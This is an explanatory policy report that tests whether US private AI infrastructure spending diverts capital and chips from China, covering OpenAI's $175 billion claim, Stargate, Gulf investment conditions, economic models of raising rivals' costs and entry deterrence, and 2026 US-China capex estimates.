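# Can large US private investment in AI infrastructure limit China's access to AI funding and compute?

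## What is claimed, and who claims it?

American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these companies and officials in Washington defend the spending partly as a way to hold back China. They argue first that investors around the world have a limited amount of money for large projects, so money that goes into American data centres can't go to Chinese projects.

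OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, claimed in a short policy paper of 13 November 2024, *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*, that US-backed projects would help attract an estimated $175 billion "currently sitting in global funds" that would otherwise flow to projects backed by China (OpenAI, 2024). Two months later, on releasing its *Economic Blueprint*, the company warned that if the United States failed to attract the funds, "they will flow to China-backed projects" and strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence abroad (OpenAI, 2025). The warning appears twice in the full text, *AI in America* (OpenAI, 2025).

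### What an AI data centre consists of

An AI data centre is a group of very large buildings full of computers, with the power lines, transformers and cooling plant that keep them running. The computers hold AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, a Californian company that designs its chips and pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and in China Huawei sells a line called Ascend. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside each processor and consists of memory chips stacked in layers to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Network links join thousands of AI chips so they can work on one model together. The capacity to train and run models is usually called compute.

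Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. A chip with twice the H100's rated performance counts as two. The unit allows rough comparisons between countries but hides differences in memory, networking and software.

AI infrastructure consists of chips, buildings, networks and power supply. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud data centre operations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's paper *Infrastructure is Destiny* (September 2024) describes a single campus that would hold 2 million GPUs, cost $100 billion and draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. That comes to $50,000 and 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the buildings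 and cooling.

Export controls are US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology to China. A company needs a licence to sell China a chip above a set performance level, and the US government can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

### Tracing the $175 billion

The November blueprint gives no source for its figure. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had used the number earlier that autumn in an opinion article in The Hill, *Infrastructure is destiny in the AI era*, where he attributed it to "an outside estimate calculated for OpenAI". OpenAI gives more detail in a footnote to the September paper, which cites an industry report, a market update from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, and Preqin, a firm that sells data on private investment funds. The footnote also lists search filters: infrastructure as the asset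 class; energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities as the sectors; and strategies ranging from low-risk "core" holdings to opportunistic ones and debt.

The estimate is the total money in infrastructure funds found by a search across four sectors. The footnote includes neither the list of funds nor the date of the search, so an outsider cannot redo the sum. Paul Roetzer had the same problem in January 2025. In the Marketing AI Institute's *Inside OpenAI's Blueprint to Reshape America's AI Future*, he warned that people repeat such numbers without knowing where they came from, and that the true figure "could be less, it could be way more".

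$175 billion is a plausible figure for uninvested infrastructure money. According to Preqin's *Infrastructure dry powder as share of AUM falls to record low* (2024), infrastructure funds worldwide had $335 billion in early 2024 that investors had promised and managers had not yet spent, so OpenAI's figure would be about half of the total. There is no support for treating the $175 billion as money meant for AI, because none of the search filters mentions AI or data centres. The telecommunications funds surely include some data-centre money, but the search would also have included funds for wind farms, gas pipelines and water companies.

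OpenAI's description of the $175 billion changed. In a filing of 4 November 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, OpenAI (2024) still wrote of "global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed". By January 2025, OpenAI described the same money as "awaiting investment in AI projects". In March, writing to the White House's science office on OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2025) replaced the figure with "hundreds of billions of dollars" and cited no source for it.

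The bolder half of the claim is that money not invested in US-backed projects would go to China-backed ones. The September paper, the November filing and the November blueprint all say "there is no third option". Fund data suggest otherwise. Over 90% of the capital that infrastructure funds raised in the second quarter of 2024 was for North America and Europe, according to Preqin's *Investors remain upbeat about private markets' performance and potential*. A manager who has promised investors North American assets does not move the money to China when a US project falls through. One quarter of fundraising is thin evidence, and Preqin also found investors searching more often for funds aimed at Asia and the Pacific. But that region includes Japan, India and Australia, where a fund could invest in a solar park, for example, instead of a US-backed or China-backed AI project.

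The $175 billion is also small compared with the ambitions it supports, since it would pay for fewer than two campuses at OpenAI's own price of $100 billion each.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, eight days after the *Economic Blueprint* came out, President Trump launched a new company called Stargate at the White House with Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. The company planned to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure in the United States "for OpenAI", starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) names the first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the financing, and was to raise part of the first $100 billion as debt from outside lenders,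 according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

So two of the four founding shareholders were foreign, and one drew on the wealth of a Gulf state, the kind of investor OpenAI's argument depends on. At the launch, President Trump listed Stargate, a separate SoftBank pledge and $20 billion from the Dubai property developer DAMAC. Without offering evidence, he called this "money that normally would have gone to China or other countries", and China in particular (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*).

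The investors' own remarks give little support to the claim that their money was diverted from China. Son said he would not have decided on the project had Trump lost the election, but he did not mention passing over a Chinese project. Ellison said that ten buildings were already going up in Texas. The Gulf's interest was not new either. According to S&P Global (2025), Altman said in February 2024 that he was in talks with the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and others about raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion for chipmaking. Some of this money was probably heading for American AI before anyone presented it as China's loss.

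### Officials and investors take it up

A milder form of the argument reached official policy in February 2025. The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a presidential memorandum, welcomes investment from allies with "tremendous sovereign wealth funds" (state-owned investors) and promises them a fast track into American technology companies. The more foreign investors distance themselves from China, the easier their access becomes, and those on the fast track must avoid partnering with America's adversaries. The memorandum also promises new rules to stop American money from reaching Chinese industries with military uses.

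In May 2025, after Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that he wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI" and its infrastructure "as opposed to Chinese infrastructure". He added, in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, that the deals required these countries to invest at least as much in the United States as they spent on data centres at home. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also count "unlocking Gulf investment capital" for US-led AI among the purposes of the agreements. However, Fortune (2025) reported that some China hawks saw OpenAI's projects in the Middle East as a national security risk, which Sacks rejected.

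Later officials have talked more about building a lead than about diverting money. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told reporters that he wanted an American edge "so steep, so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it", according to Decode39, an Italian foreign-affairs news site. He was explaining Pax Silica, a US-led grouping for technology supply chains that by mid-2026 included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes the criticism that the grouping is non-binding. Helberg has also announced a consortium with SoftBank, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and Singapore's Temasek to steer capital into technology, minerals and transport, according to E&E News' *Trump, global investors launch mineral, energy consortium*.

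Responding to Stargate, Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush predicted another $1 trillion of American AI investment and described it as part of a game of "high-stakes poker with China", as Nolan reported in *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* (2025). Ives was writing about rivalry and tariffs, and did not predict that Chinese companies would run short of funds.

### OpenAI's interest and its early critics

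OpenAI stood to gain from the policies that the argument supports. The proposals in the November blueprint include special zones with faster permits, and government commitments to buy energy so that private investors face less risk. In March 2025 Lehane added government guarantees, tax credits and loans. He also wrote in The Hill that OpenAI was weighing partnerships with private investors to pay for new campuses, so the company was itself looking for some of the global capital it was advising Washington about. Maginative's *AI in America* listed OpenAI at the time among the companies that the zones and public funding would help. In late 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for the company's borrowing and then, after an outcry, said that it was not seeking one, according to Harici's *OpenAI's $1.4 trillion AI plan raises 'too big to fail' concerns*.

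The angriest early response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, he called the summary "highly disingenuous" and counted the $175 billion among its threats. He concluded that OpenAI wants no enforced constraints "and they want our money". Yet he agreed with most of the concrete requests, especially those on electricity. He objected to a lack of candour and did not examine the number. A self-interested claim can still be true, so OpenAI's interest is mainly a reason to check the figure, which holds up poorly when checked.

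Another doubt was whether AI would need so much infrastructure. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply, and GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* raised the possibility that demand for data centres "could fall through the floor". Demand did not collapse. A more lasting objection comes from OpenAI's own submission of March 2025, in which Lehane lists among China's advantages its ability to quickly marshal "the enormous sums needed" to develop chips at home. If Beijing can do that, losing some foreign infrastructure money should matter little to it.

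By autumn 2025, OpenAI had shifted its emphasis to electricity. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) opens with the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), published a month later, identifies a growing electricity shortfall as the threat to the American lead.

### Three claims and a test

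Statements like Trump's and Lehane's combine three claims that need different evidence. The attraction claim is that the buildout draws foreign capital into the United States. The capital claim is that less money goes to Chinese AI as a result. The compute claim is that China has less computing capacity for AI, either because American buyers have taken the chips or because there is less money to buy them.

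The claim that the US attracts capital is the easiest of these to show, but it proves the least about China's access to funding or compute. If MGX put $1 billion into Stargate that it would otherwise have put into European airports, the US would attract $1 billion without taking any from China. If the money would otherwise have gone to a Chinese company, the claim that China loses capital would hold for that $1 billion, at least until a Chinese bank replaced it. Even if the company lost the money, it might have no less compute, because it may have lacked permission to buy chips rather than the cash.

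The compute claim has no supporter as prominent as those of the other two claims. Lehane wrote about denying China chips through "strict export controls" and a worldwide ban on Huawei's hardware. He did not suggest that American companies could buy up the supply. The most similar argument, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, is that each AI chip China exports to the Gulf is "one less chip available in China" because China cannot make enough of them. The compute claim applies the same reasoning to American purchases. It holds only if supply is fixed and China could have bought those chips.

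Testing any of the three claims requires estimating something nobody can observe, which is what China would have had if the United States had built less and all other policies had stayed the same. Those policies include export controls, American limits on investing in China, and Beijing's support for its own industry. Comparing China's position before and after the American build-out can't isolate the effect of that construction, because several of these policies changed while the data centres were going up. For example, if foreign investors leave China in a year when American construction doubles, the cause may be a new US rule or a slump in China.

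OpenAI's "no third option" claim is an extreme answer to this question, since it implies that every dollar America fails to attract goes to China. The Gulf deals are harder to judge. A fund that sells a Chinese holding to qualify for the White House's fast track is responding to a rule, so the sale is a result of the buildout only to the extent that the buildout made the fund want to qualify. That extent is hard to determine because the offer and the condition were introduced together.

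## How could American spending limit a rival's money and chips?

American spending could reduce China's funding or compute in four ways. Investors could choose American projects over Chinese ones (capital diversion). American buyers could bid up the price of chips and other scarce inputs (raising a rival's costs). American companies could build so much capacity early that Chinese companies would expect their own data centres to be unprofitable (pre-emptive capacity). American companies or officials could require partners to give up Chinese ties in return for access to American technology (conditional deals).

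### Capital diversion

OpenAI's case rests on capital diversion. Diversion limits China's AI funding only if foreign investors pass over Chinese AI projects they would otherwise have backed and nobody in China replaces that money.

A short formula combines these conditions:

**loss to Chinese AI spending = extra US inflow × diversion ratio × (1 − replacement share)**

The extra US inflow is the additional foreign money that the American buildout attracts. The diversion ratio is how many dollars of foreign investment Chinese AI loses for each extra dollar the US attracts. The replacement share is the fraction of this loss that China makes up from domestic sources, such as state banks or its technology companies' profits.

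Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buildout attracts an extra $100 billion from abroad and that the diversion ratio is 0.1. Chinese AI projects then lose $10 billion of foreign money. Chinese AI spending falls by $1 billion if domestic sources replace 90% of that loss, but by $8 billion if they replace only 20%.

OpenAI's statement that there is "no third option" amounts to a diversion ratio of 1. At that ratio, Chinese AI would lose $175 billion from a $175 billion inflow if none of the lost funding were replaced. With a ratio of 0.1 and 90% of the lost funding replaced, it would lose $1.75 billion.

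China also cannot lose more foreign money than it would have received. If foreigners would have put $5 billion into Chinese AI, it can lose at most $5 billion, however much the United States attracts. The ratio could be negative, meaning that foreign investment in China rises, if the American boom made investors keener on AI everywhere and some of them invested in Chinese companies. The replacement share could exceed 100% if officials in Beijing responded to a foreign withdrawal by spending more than the foreigners would have.

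The effect also depends on what kind of investment foreigners give up. A Chinese company loses funding only when a fund declines to buy new shares or make a new loan. When a fund sells its existing shares to another investor, the company keeps all its cash, although a lower share price makes later fundraising more expensive.

Some scarcity of capital is plausible at the scale of the current boom. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) lists capital markets' capacity to finance up to $9 trillion of capital expenditure in five years as one of the limits on the AI race. But scarce capital would not necessarily hurt Chinese companies. Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, described American companies competing with one another for capital and for Nvidia's chips. A foreign fund's investment in OpenAI may therefore leave less money for another American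 company.

Much of the buildout also needs no foreign money. The United States holds roughly 40% of the world's equity by one measure, according to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026). A data centre that an American company pays for out of its own profits adds nothing to the inflow in the formula. American investors might keep some money at home that they would otherwise have sent to China, which would add to China's loss. However, US outbound investment rules already prohibit some of those investments, and the effect of those rules is separate from that of the buildout.

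### Raising a rival's costs

American buyers could leave China with fewer chips by pushing up the price, even if China's funding did not fall. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives the standard economic account of this tactic. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive a rival out of business, raising a rival's costs requires neither short-term losses nor more money than the rival has. It can also work if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs soon produces less.

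The tactic usually raises the company's own costs too, but when rivals supply less, the company can charge more. Salop and Scheffman showed that the tactic raises the company's profit if the price rises more than the company's average cost does at its original level of output.

A later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), analysed "overbuying", in which a company buys extra amounts of an input to make it more expensive for rivals. In the paper's most extreme example, the supply of the input is fixed and the company has no use for it, but can still gain by buying some. If the supply is 10 units, the company's production cost is 2 per unit, and customers buy 100 units minus the price, the paper's equations imply that the company buys 4 units of the input. Its smaller rivals, which need one unit of input for each unit they make, cut production from 10 to 6, and the company's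 sales rise from 44 to 48. Its profit rises from 1,936 to 1,952, even after it has paid for the 4 units of input.

American companies buy AI chips to use them, but their purchases can still leave other buyers with fewer. Suppose factories can make only 100,000 chips this year. An American company has $1.8 billion to spend on them and a Chinese company has $1.2 billion. If both spend everything, the price is $30,000 per chip and the Chinese company gets 40,000 chips. If the American company then raises and spends another $1 billion, the price rises to $40,000 and the Chinese company's $1.2 billion buys only 30,000. To keep getting 40,000, the Chinese company would have to spend about $1.87 billion, because its own extra spending would raise the price further.

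Now suppose that US law bars all sales to the Chinese company. The American company gets all 100,000 chips whether it spends $1.8 billion or $2.8 billion. The extra $1 billion goes to the chipmaker and doesn't reduce the Chinese company's supply, because the law has already cut that supply from 40,000 chips to zero.

The effect is different if a licence limits how many chips the Chinese company may buy. With a limit of 20,000, the company buys all 20,000 both before and after the American company raises more money, but it pays $250 million more in total afterwards. It can afford its full quota unless the price rises above $60,000 per chip.

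| Rule on sales to the Chinese company | American budget | Price per chip | American company's chips | Chinese company's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.8 billion | $30,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| No limit | $2.8 billion | $40,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| At most 20,000 chips | $1.8 billion | $22,500 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| At most 20,000 chips | $2.8 billion | $35,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Complete ban | $1.8 billion | $18,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
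| Complete ban | $2.8 billion | $28,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Outbidding can therefore matter only for inputs that China can still legally buy, such as licensed chips, some components and rented computers abroad. Smuggled chips are a partial exception, since smugglers also have to pay the market price. Beijing's policy can shorten the list of legal purchases. According to Chronicles' *The Computing Arms Race of Cold War 2.0*, Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips but loosened its limits on the weaker H20, while Beijing pressed Chinese technology companies not to buy from Nvidia. Companies that obey would not buy those chips anyway, so higher American bids do not deprive them of any.

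Even where China is allowed to buy chips, American spending reduces its access only while supply stays fixed. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, including those in China. A buyer that makes its own inputs is also partly protected from high prices. In an example from Salop and Scheffman, a company that makes half of its own supply directly bears only half of a price rise. They used this to explain why such a company can afford to raise its rivals' costs, but a Chinese company that designs its own chips is protected in the same way, provided it can get them made.

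Salop and Scheffman left rivals' counter-moves out of their models and thought rivals had limited room to make them. China may have more room than an ordinary company. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, it controls 98% of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and processes 90% of rare earths. During a trade dispute with the United States, China imposed export controls on critical minerals and then withdrew them.

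American companies also have little reason to use the tactic on purpose. A company that bought more chips than it needed to hurt China would pay for all the extra chips, while its American competitors shared any benefit and paid more for their own chips. Any harm to China is more likely to be a side effect of purchases companies make for other reasons.

Buyers can also cut off rivals' supply by contract, without outbidding them. In 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its rivals, without buying that power itself, according to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article in an American Enterprise Institute journal. An AI company could try a similar contract with a chip supplier, but it would add nothing for chips the supplier is already barred from selling to China.

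### Pre-emptive capacity

The third route works through a rival's expectations. Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that established companies can keep a newcomer out by having enough capacity to make its entry unprofitable. Some of that capacity may stand idle while the newcomer stays away. This deters entry partly because the investment is irreversible, so the newcomer cannot hope that the established companies will undo it.

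Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, examined how an established company's earlier decisions affect what a newcomer expects to happen after it enters. According to AUEB's lecture notes, *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Spence's result depended on a threat to flood the market that might not be credible. Once a newcomer has entered, the established company may earn more by leaving its spare plant idle, and a newcomer that expects this will not be deterred. In the version taught by MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), the established company must invest until the newcomer's expected profit after entry is no higher than the cost of entering.

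Applied to AI, the argument is that American companies build so many data centres that everyone expects AI services to become cheap. Suppose a Chinese company is considering a $20 billion data centre. It would build if it expected to earn $25 billion from the project over its lifetime, after running costs, but not if the American buildout reduced that to $15 billion. This works only if the two countries' companies compete for at least some of the same customers. The overlap is incomplete because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

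Deterrence fails if the rival has reasons to build other than profit. Suppose the Chinese government values having the data centre under its own control at $10 billion, on top of what the centre earns. The project is then worth $25 billion even with the American buildout, and the government has reason to cover the company's loss. To stop the project, the buildout would have to push expected earnings below $10 billion. If the American lead makes the Chinese government feel less secure, it may value the data centre even more, and the buildout would encourage the investment it was meant to prevent.

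Beijing probably considers more than profit. An opinion article from RealClearWire (2025) describes AI and the chip supply chain as central to Xi Jinping's plans for the Communist Party's stability and the country's self-reliance. In April 2026, Beijing blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. A Business Times commentary on that decision, *为什么决定中美人工智能竞赛走向的是国家安全，而非市场力量*, argues that national security, rather than market forces, determines the course of the AI race.

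A government that counts AI's wider benefits also has an economic reason to pay for data centres that a private company would reject. Much of AI's value goes to the companies and people who use it, so private investors spend less on it than would be best for society, according to Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026). This reason does not guarantee state funding, though, and Caixin Global also describes Chinese AI investment as "sputtering". Private Chinese companies still have to worry about losses, so pre-emption could discourage some of them wherever the state does not step in.

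The American commitment also has to be irreversible, but companies can cancel projects they have announced. Palladium reported that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Oracle abandoned an expansion of nearly a gigawatt at Stargate's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, even though they had arranged the financing. The main campus, with a planned 1.2 gigawatts, still supplies OpenAI with compute. A Chinese planner would therefore be wise to count the chips already running and ignore much of the capacity that has only been announced.

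A newcomer can also make commitments. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* models companies with large fixed costs that they can avoid by closing down. In this model, a newcomer can commit to so much capacity that the established company leaves the market. To prevent this, the established company typically has to build less at the start, rather than more, as is usually advised. A newcomer with government backing would find it easier to commit to that much capacity.

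Time also weakens pre-emption. The University of Ferrara's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* summarises Dixit's model as having only two steps and no delays. But data centres take years to build, and their chips become outdated within a few years, so American companies would have to renew the commitment repeatedly. Growing demand may also absorb capacity that looked excessive when companies ordered it. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) adds a second period to this kind of model for that reason.

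### The comparison with the Soviet Union

A country could also use spending to exhaust its rival. Salop and Scheffman noted that a company can raise its rivals' costs through a race in research or advertising if less efficient rivals have to match its spending. Some writers on AI see a precedent in the Cold War. The arms race that Ronald Reagan began in the early 1980s nearly bankrupted the Soviet Union, according to Chronicles, which draws the parallel mainly to warn about the costs and dangers of an AI race. In *Star Wars Syndrome*, Sen and Pradhan (2025) compare Stargate with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, which was part of that arms race, and regard both projects as counterproductive.

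Soviet documents give little support to the idea that SDI drew Moscow into a ruinous race. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, but most of the projects in them already existed, and the leadership did not commit to deploying any of the systems. A Soviet commission had concluded that even prototypes of the most futuristic weapons, such as lasers, were unlikely before about 2000. Moscow soon avoided matching the American programme by concentrating on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could counter a shield.

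Podvig concluded that SDI affected Soviet policy but did not bring the end of the Cold War closer. His evidence shows how a rival can respond to expensive technology with something cheaper, but it covers only one programme, so it does not establish whether the arms race as a whole strained the Soviet economy. The Soviet defence industry also used SDI to promote its own projects. Chinese chipmakers could likewise cite the American buildout when they ask Beijing for money, which would raise the replacement share.

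The Chinese scholars Xu and Wang (2024), in *竞争性战略对大国军事安全竞争的引导与塑造*, describe Reagan's approach as a trap in which one power draws another into contests that put the other at a disadvantage. They write about military rivalry, not AI, and hope to help rising powers avoid such traps. Leaders who accepted this lesson might decline to match American spending dollar for dollar. The race could also exhaust the country that started it. The outcome may depend mainly on which side can pay for a long contest without using up its resources, according to *Войната за AI могъщество*, a Bulgarian news site's summary of an analysis in Foreign Affairs.

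### Conditions attached to deals

In a conditional deal, the US government or an American company offers a third country access to American chips, models or investment opportunities. In return, it asks the country to drop a Chinese supplier, sell a Chinese investment or keep Chinese users out of a data centre. The country should accept if the benefits of American access outweigh the loss of the Chinese tie and any harm from Beijing's retaliation.

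OpenAI's November 2024 blueprint contained a version of this idea. It proposed a network of allies that could include the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, with data centres there and "appropriate measures to safeguard technology". The bloc would be large enough to compete with China's own AI alliances. According to *Войната за AI могъщество*, Washington now offers partners its leading models, chips and infrastructure and expects them to follow US export restrictions and depend less on Chinese technology.

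Suppose a Gulf fund gives up a planned $2 billion investment in a Chinese AI company to qualify for a $20 billion American deal. The diversion ratio is 0.1, the same as if the fund had run short of money, although it could have afforded both investments and dropped the Chinese one only because the American deal required it. Such a condition can therefore divert money even when capital is not scarce, but someone must be able to check and enforce it, since a fund could otherwise invest in China through an intermediary.

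A partner government has less reason to accept American conditions if it can get a cheap and adequate system from China. Beijing supports its AI companies with capital, subsidised compute and diplomatic backing, according to CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*. If one country does turn China away, China loses little as long as another will take the same investment or host the same data centre.

Private spending gives the United States only part of its bargaining power. If the partner mainly wants advanced chips, the power comes from Washington's ability to refuse an export licence, which it would have even if American companies built far less at home. If the partner wants a share in OpenAI or a stake in an American data centre, the power comes from the buildout, which creates those investment opportunities.

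## How much do the United States and China spend on AI infrastructure?

In 2026, American companies will spend between four and ten times as much on AI as Chinese companies, depending on what the estimate includes. For AI infrastructure alone, most estimates put the ratio at five or six to one. This gap alone does not show that American spending held China back.

### The 2026 estimates

Estimates of American spending are fairly close. Bloomberg Intelligence expects American tech giants to spend more than $740 billion on data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI*. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects over $785 billion (Caixin Global, 2026), and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* uses a figure of around $800 billion.

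These totals can differ by tens of billions of dollars depending on which companies they include. The Moody's report *Power without delivery* counts Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Oracle, the cloud company CoreWeave and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon does not publish capital spending for AWS alone, so Moody's has to estimate it. A total that used all of Amazon's capital spending would also include warehouses. The totals also depend on when the forecast was made, because companies kept raising their plans. In July, Alphabet raised its AI spending plan for 2026 to $205 billion.

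Estimates for China vary more, mainly because the largest spender, TikTok's owner ByteDance, is private and does not publish full accounts. The three biggest listed internet companies, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, spent 208 billion yuan (about $31 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. At that pace they would spend $62 billion in the year, or 8% of Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the United States. Leaving out ByteDance could therefore explain why Hindustan Times puts Chinese tech companies' investment at less than a tenth of the American level.

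World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, that the four companies, including ByteDance, will spend about $100 billion in 2026. That is one-eighth of Moody's American total. But ByteDance is planning capex of up to $70 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. If it spent all of that in 2026, the four companies' total would be about $130 billion, or one-sixth of the American total.

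Rhodium's own estimate for China is 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), 103% more than in 2025. It surveyed 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three state telecom operators, the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and four companies that build and rent out data centres. The total also includes the spending plan of ByteDance, which is not one of the 13. Moody's expects almost the same amount, $140 billion, from "leading Chinese technology companies". The two estimates may cover different companies, so their similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears.

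In November 2026, researchers affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argued that comparisons of big technology companies overstate the gap between US and Chinese AI spending. They accepted that China would spend one-eighth as much as the United States on this measure, but estimated all Chinese AI spending at $220 billion ($160 billion in capex and $60 billion for training and running models). That is about a quarter of the US total of $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*.

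| Measure for 2026 | China | United States | China as a share of the US | What the Chinese figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-tech capex, China Finance 40 Forum team (The Korea Times) | – | – | about one-eighth | Major technology companies |
| Capex, Moody's (Caixin Global, Crowdfund Insider) | $140 billion | over $785 billion | 18% | Leading technology companies |
| AI capex, Rhodium Group | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 17% | Technology companies, state telecom operators, AI developers and some data-centre landlords |
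| Chinese AI capex against the US total, China Finance 40 Forum team (The Korea Times) | $160 billion | $840 billion | 19% | AI capex, without training and running costs |
| All AI spending, China Finance 40 Forum team (The Korea Times) | $220 billion | $840 billion | 26% | AI capex plus training and running models |

The one-quarter ratio probably overstates China's spending relative to America's. The Korea Times breaks down the Chinese figure but not the American one, and $840 billion is close to other estimates of American capex alone. If the American figure leaves out most training and running costs, it should be compared with China's capex of $160 billion, which is 19% as large. Adding capex to training costs can also count the same computers twice. When Zhipu rents servers from Alibaba, Alibaba's purchase of the servers counts as capex and Zhipu's rent counts as a training cost.

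China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's, so if its capex is 17% of America's, it spends about a quarter as much relative to GDP. The forum's team expects a similar difference in the effect on growth, with AI investment adding nearly 1.3 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2026 and less than 0.4 points to China's.

### Spending that the totals miss

State telecom operators own a third of China's data-centre capacity, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Rhodium's comparison includes these operators, but a comparison limited to big technology companies omits them. Company totals also omit local governments' own spending. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes state-backed AI laboratories and pilot zones in cities from Shanghai to Shenzhen. Including spending on these would raise China's share by an unknown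 amount.

Leasing makes capex a poor measure of some companies' growth. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. Its capex includes the chips it buys for rented buildings, but the landlords pay for the buildings. Rhodium's total includes spending by four landlords. Two of them, GDS and VNET, are the only Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the US. Together they won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026, so Rhodium's total probably leaves out much of what Chinese landlords spend.

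American capex figures also leave out landlords' spending on leased data centres. The six companies that Moody's follows have signed data-centre leases worth about $1.2 trillion, so including landlords' spending in both countries might not raise China's share.

Companies also pay for some equipment before it appears in their capex. According to Rhodium, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, an amount comparable to its capex for the quarter. Capex figures therefore leave out a large part of what Tencent paid for AI that quarter, although some of the money may be counted as capex later.

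The American totals are biased in the other direction because they cover whole companies, including data centres that Microsoft or Google builds in Europe and Asia. If a fifth of Moody's $785 billion went abroad, for example, spending inside the United States would be $628 billion and China's share would be 22% instead of 18%. That adjustment would make sense for comparing construction in the two countries, but not for comparing how much compute their companies control, since Chinese companies also use foreign data centres.

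### What a dollar buys, apart from chips

Data centres cost much less to build in China than in the United States. Construction costs $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt in China and $8 million to $12 million in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. At the midpoint of each range, a 400-megawatt data centre would cost about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States.

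Cheaper labour and faster construction account for much of the difference. Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds cheaper components and state subsidies. Moody's also lists low land costs, faster approvals and tax breaks, according to VnEconomy's *Chìa khoá giúp Trung Quốc tối ưu “từng đồng vốn” AI*.

The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, was reportedly much cheaper still. The wind-turbine maker Envision delivered its first 120 megawatts in less than a year, at one-fifth the cost of comparable American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. SemiAnalysis, which visited the site, estimated the cost at below $3 million per megawatt. If that is one-fifth of the American cost, comparable American projects would cost up to $15 million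 per megawatt, well above ChinaTalk's range. Galaxy's cost is a little under a third of ChinaTalk's middle figure of $10 million.

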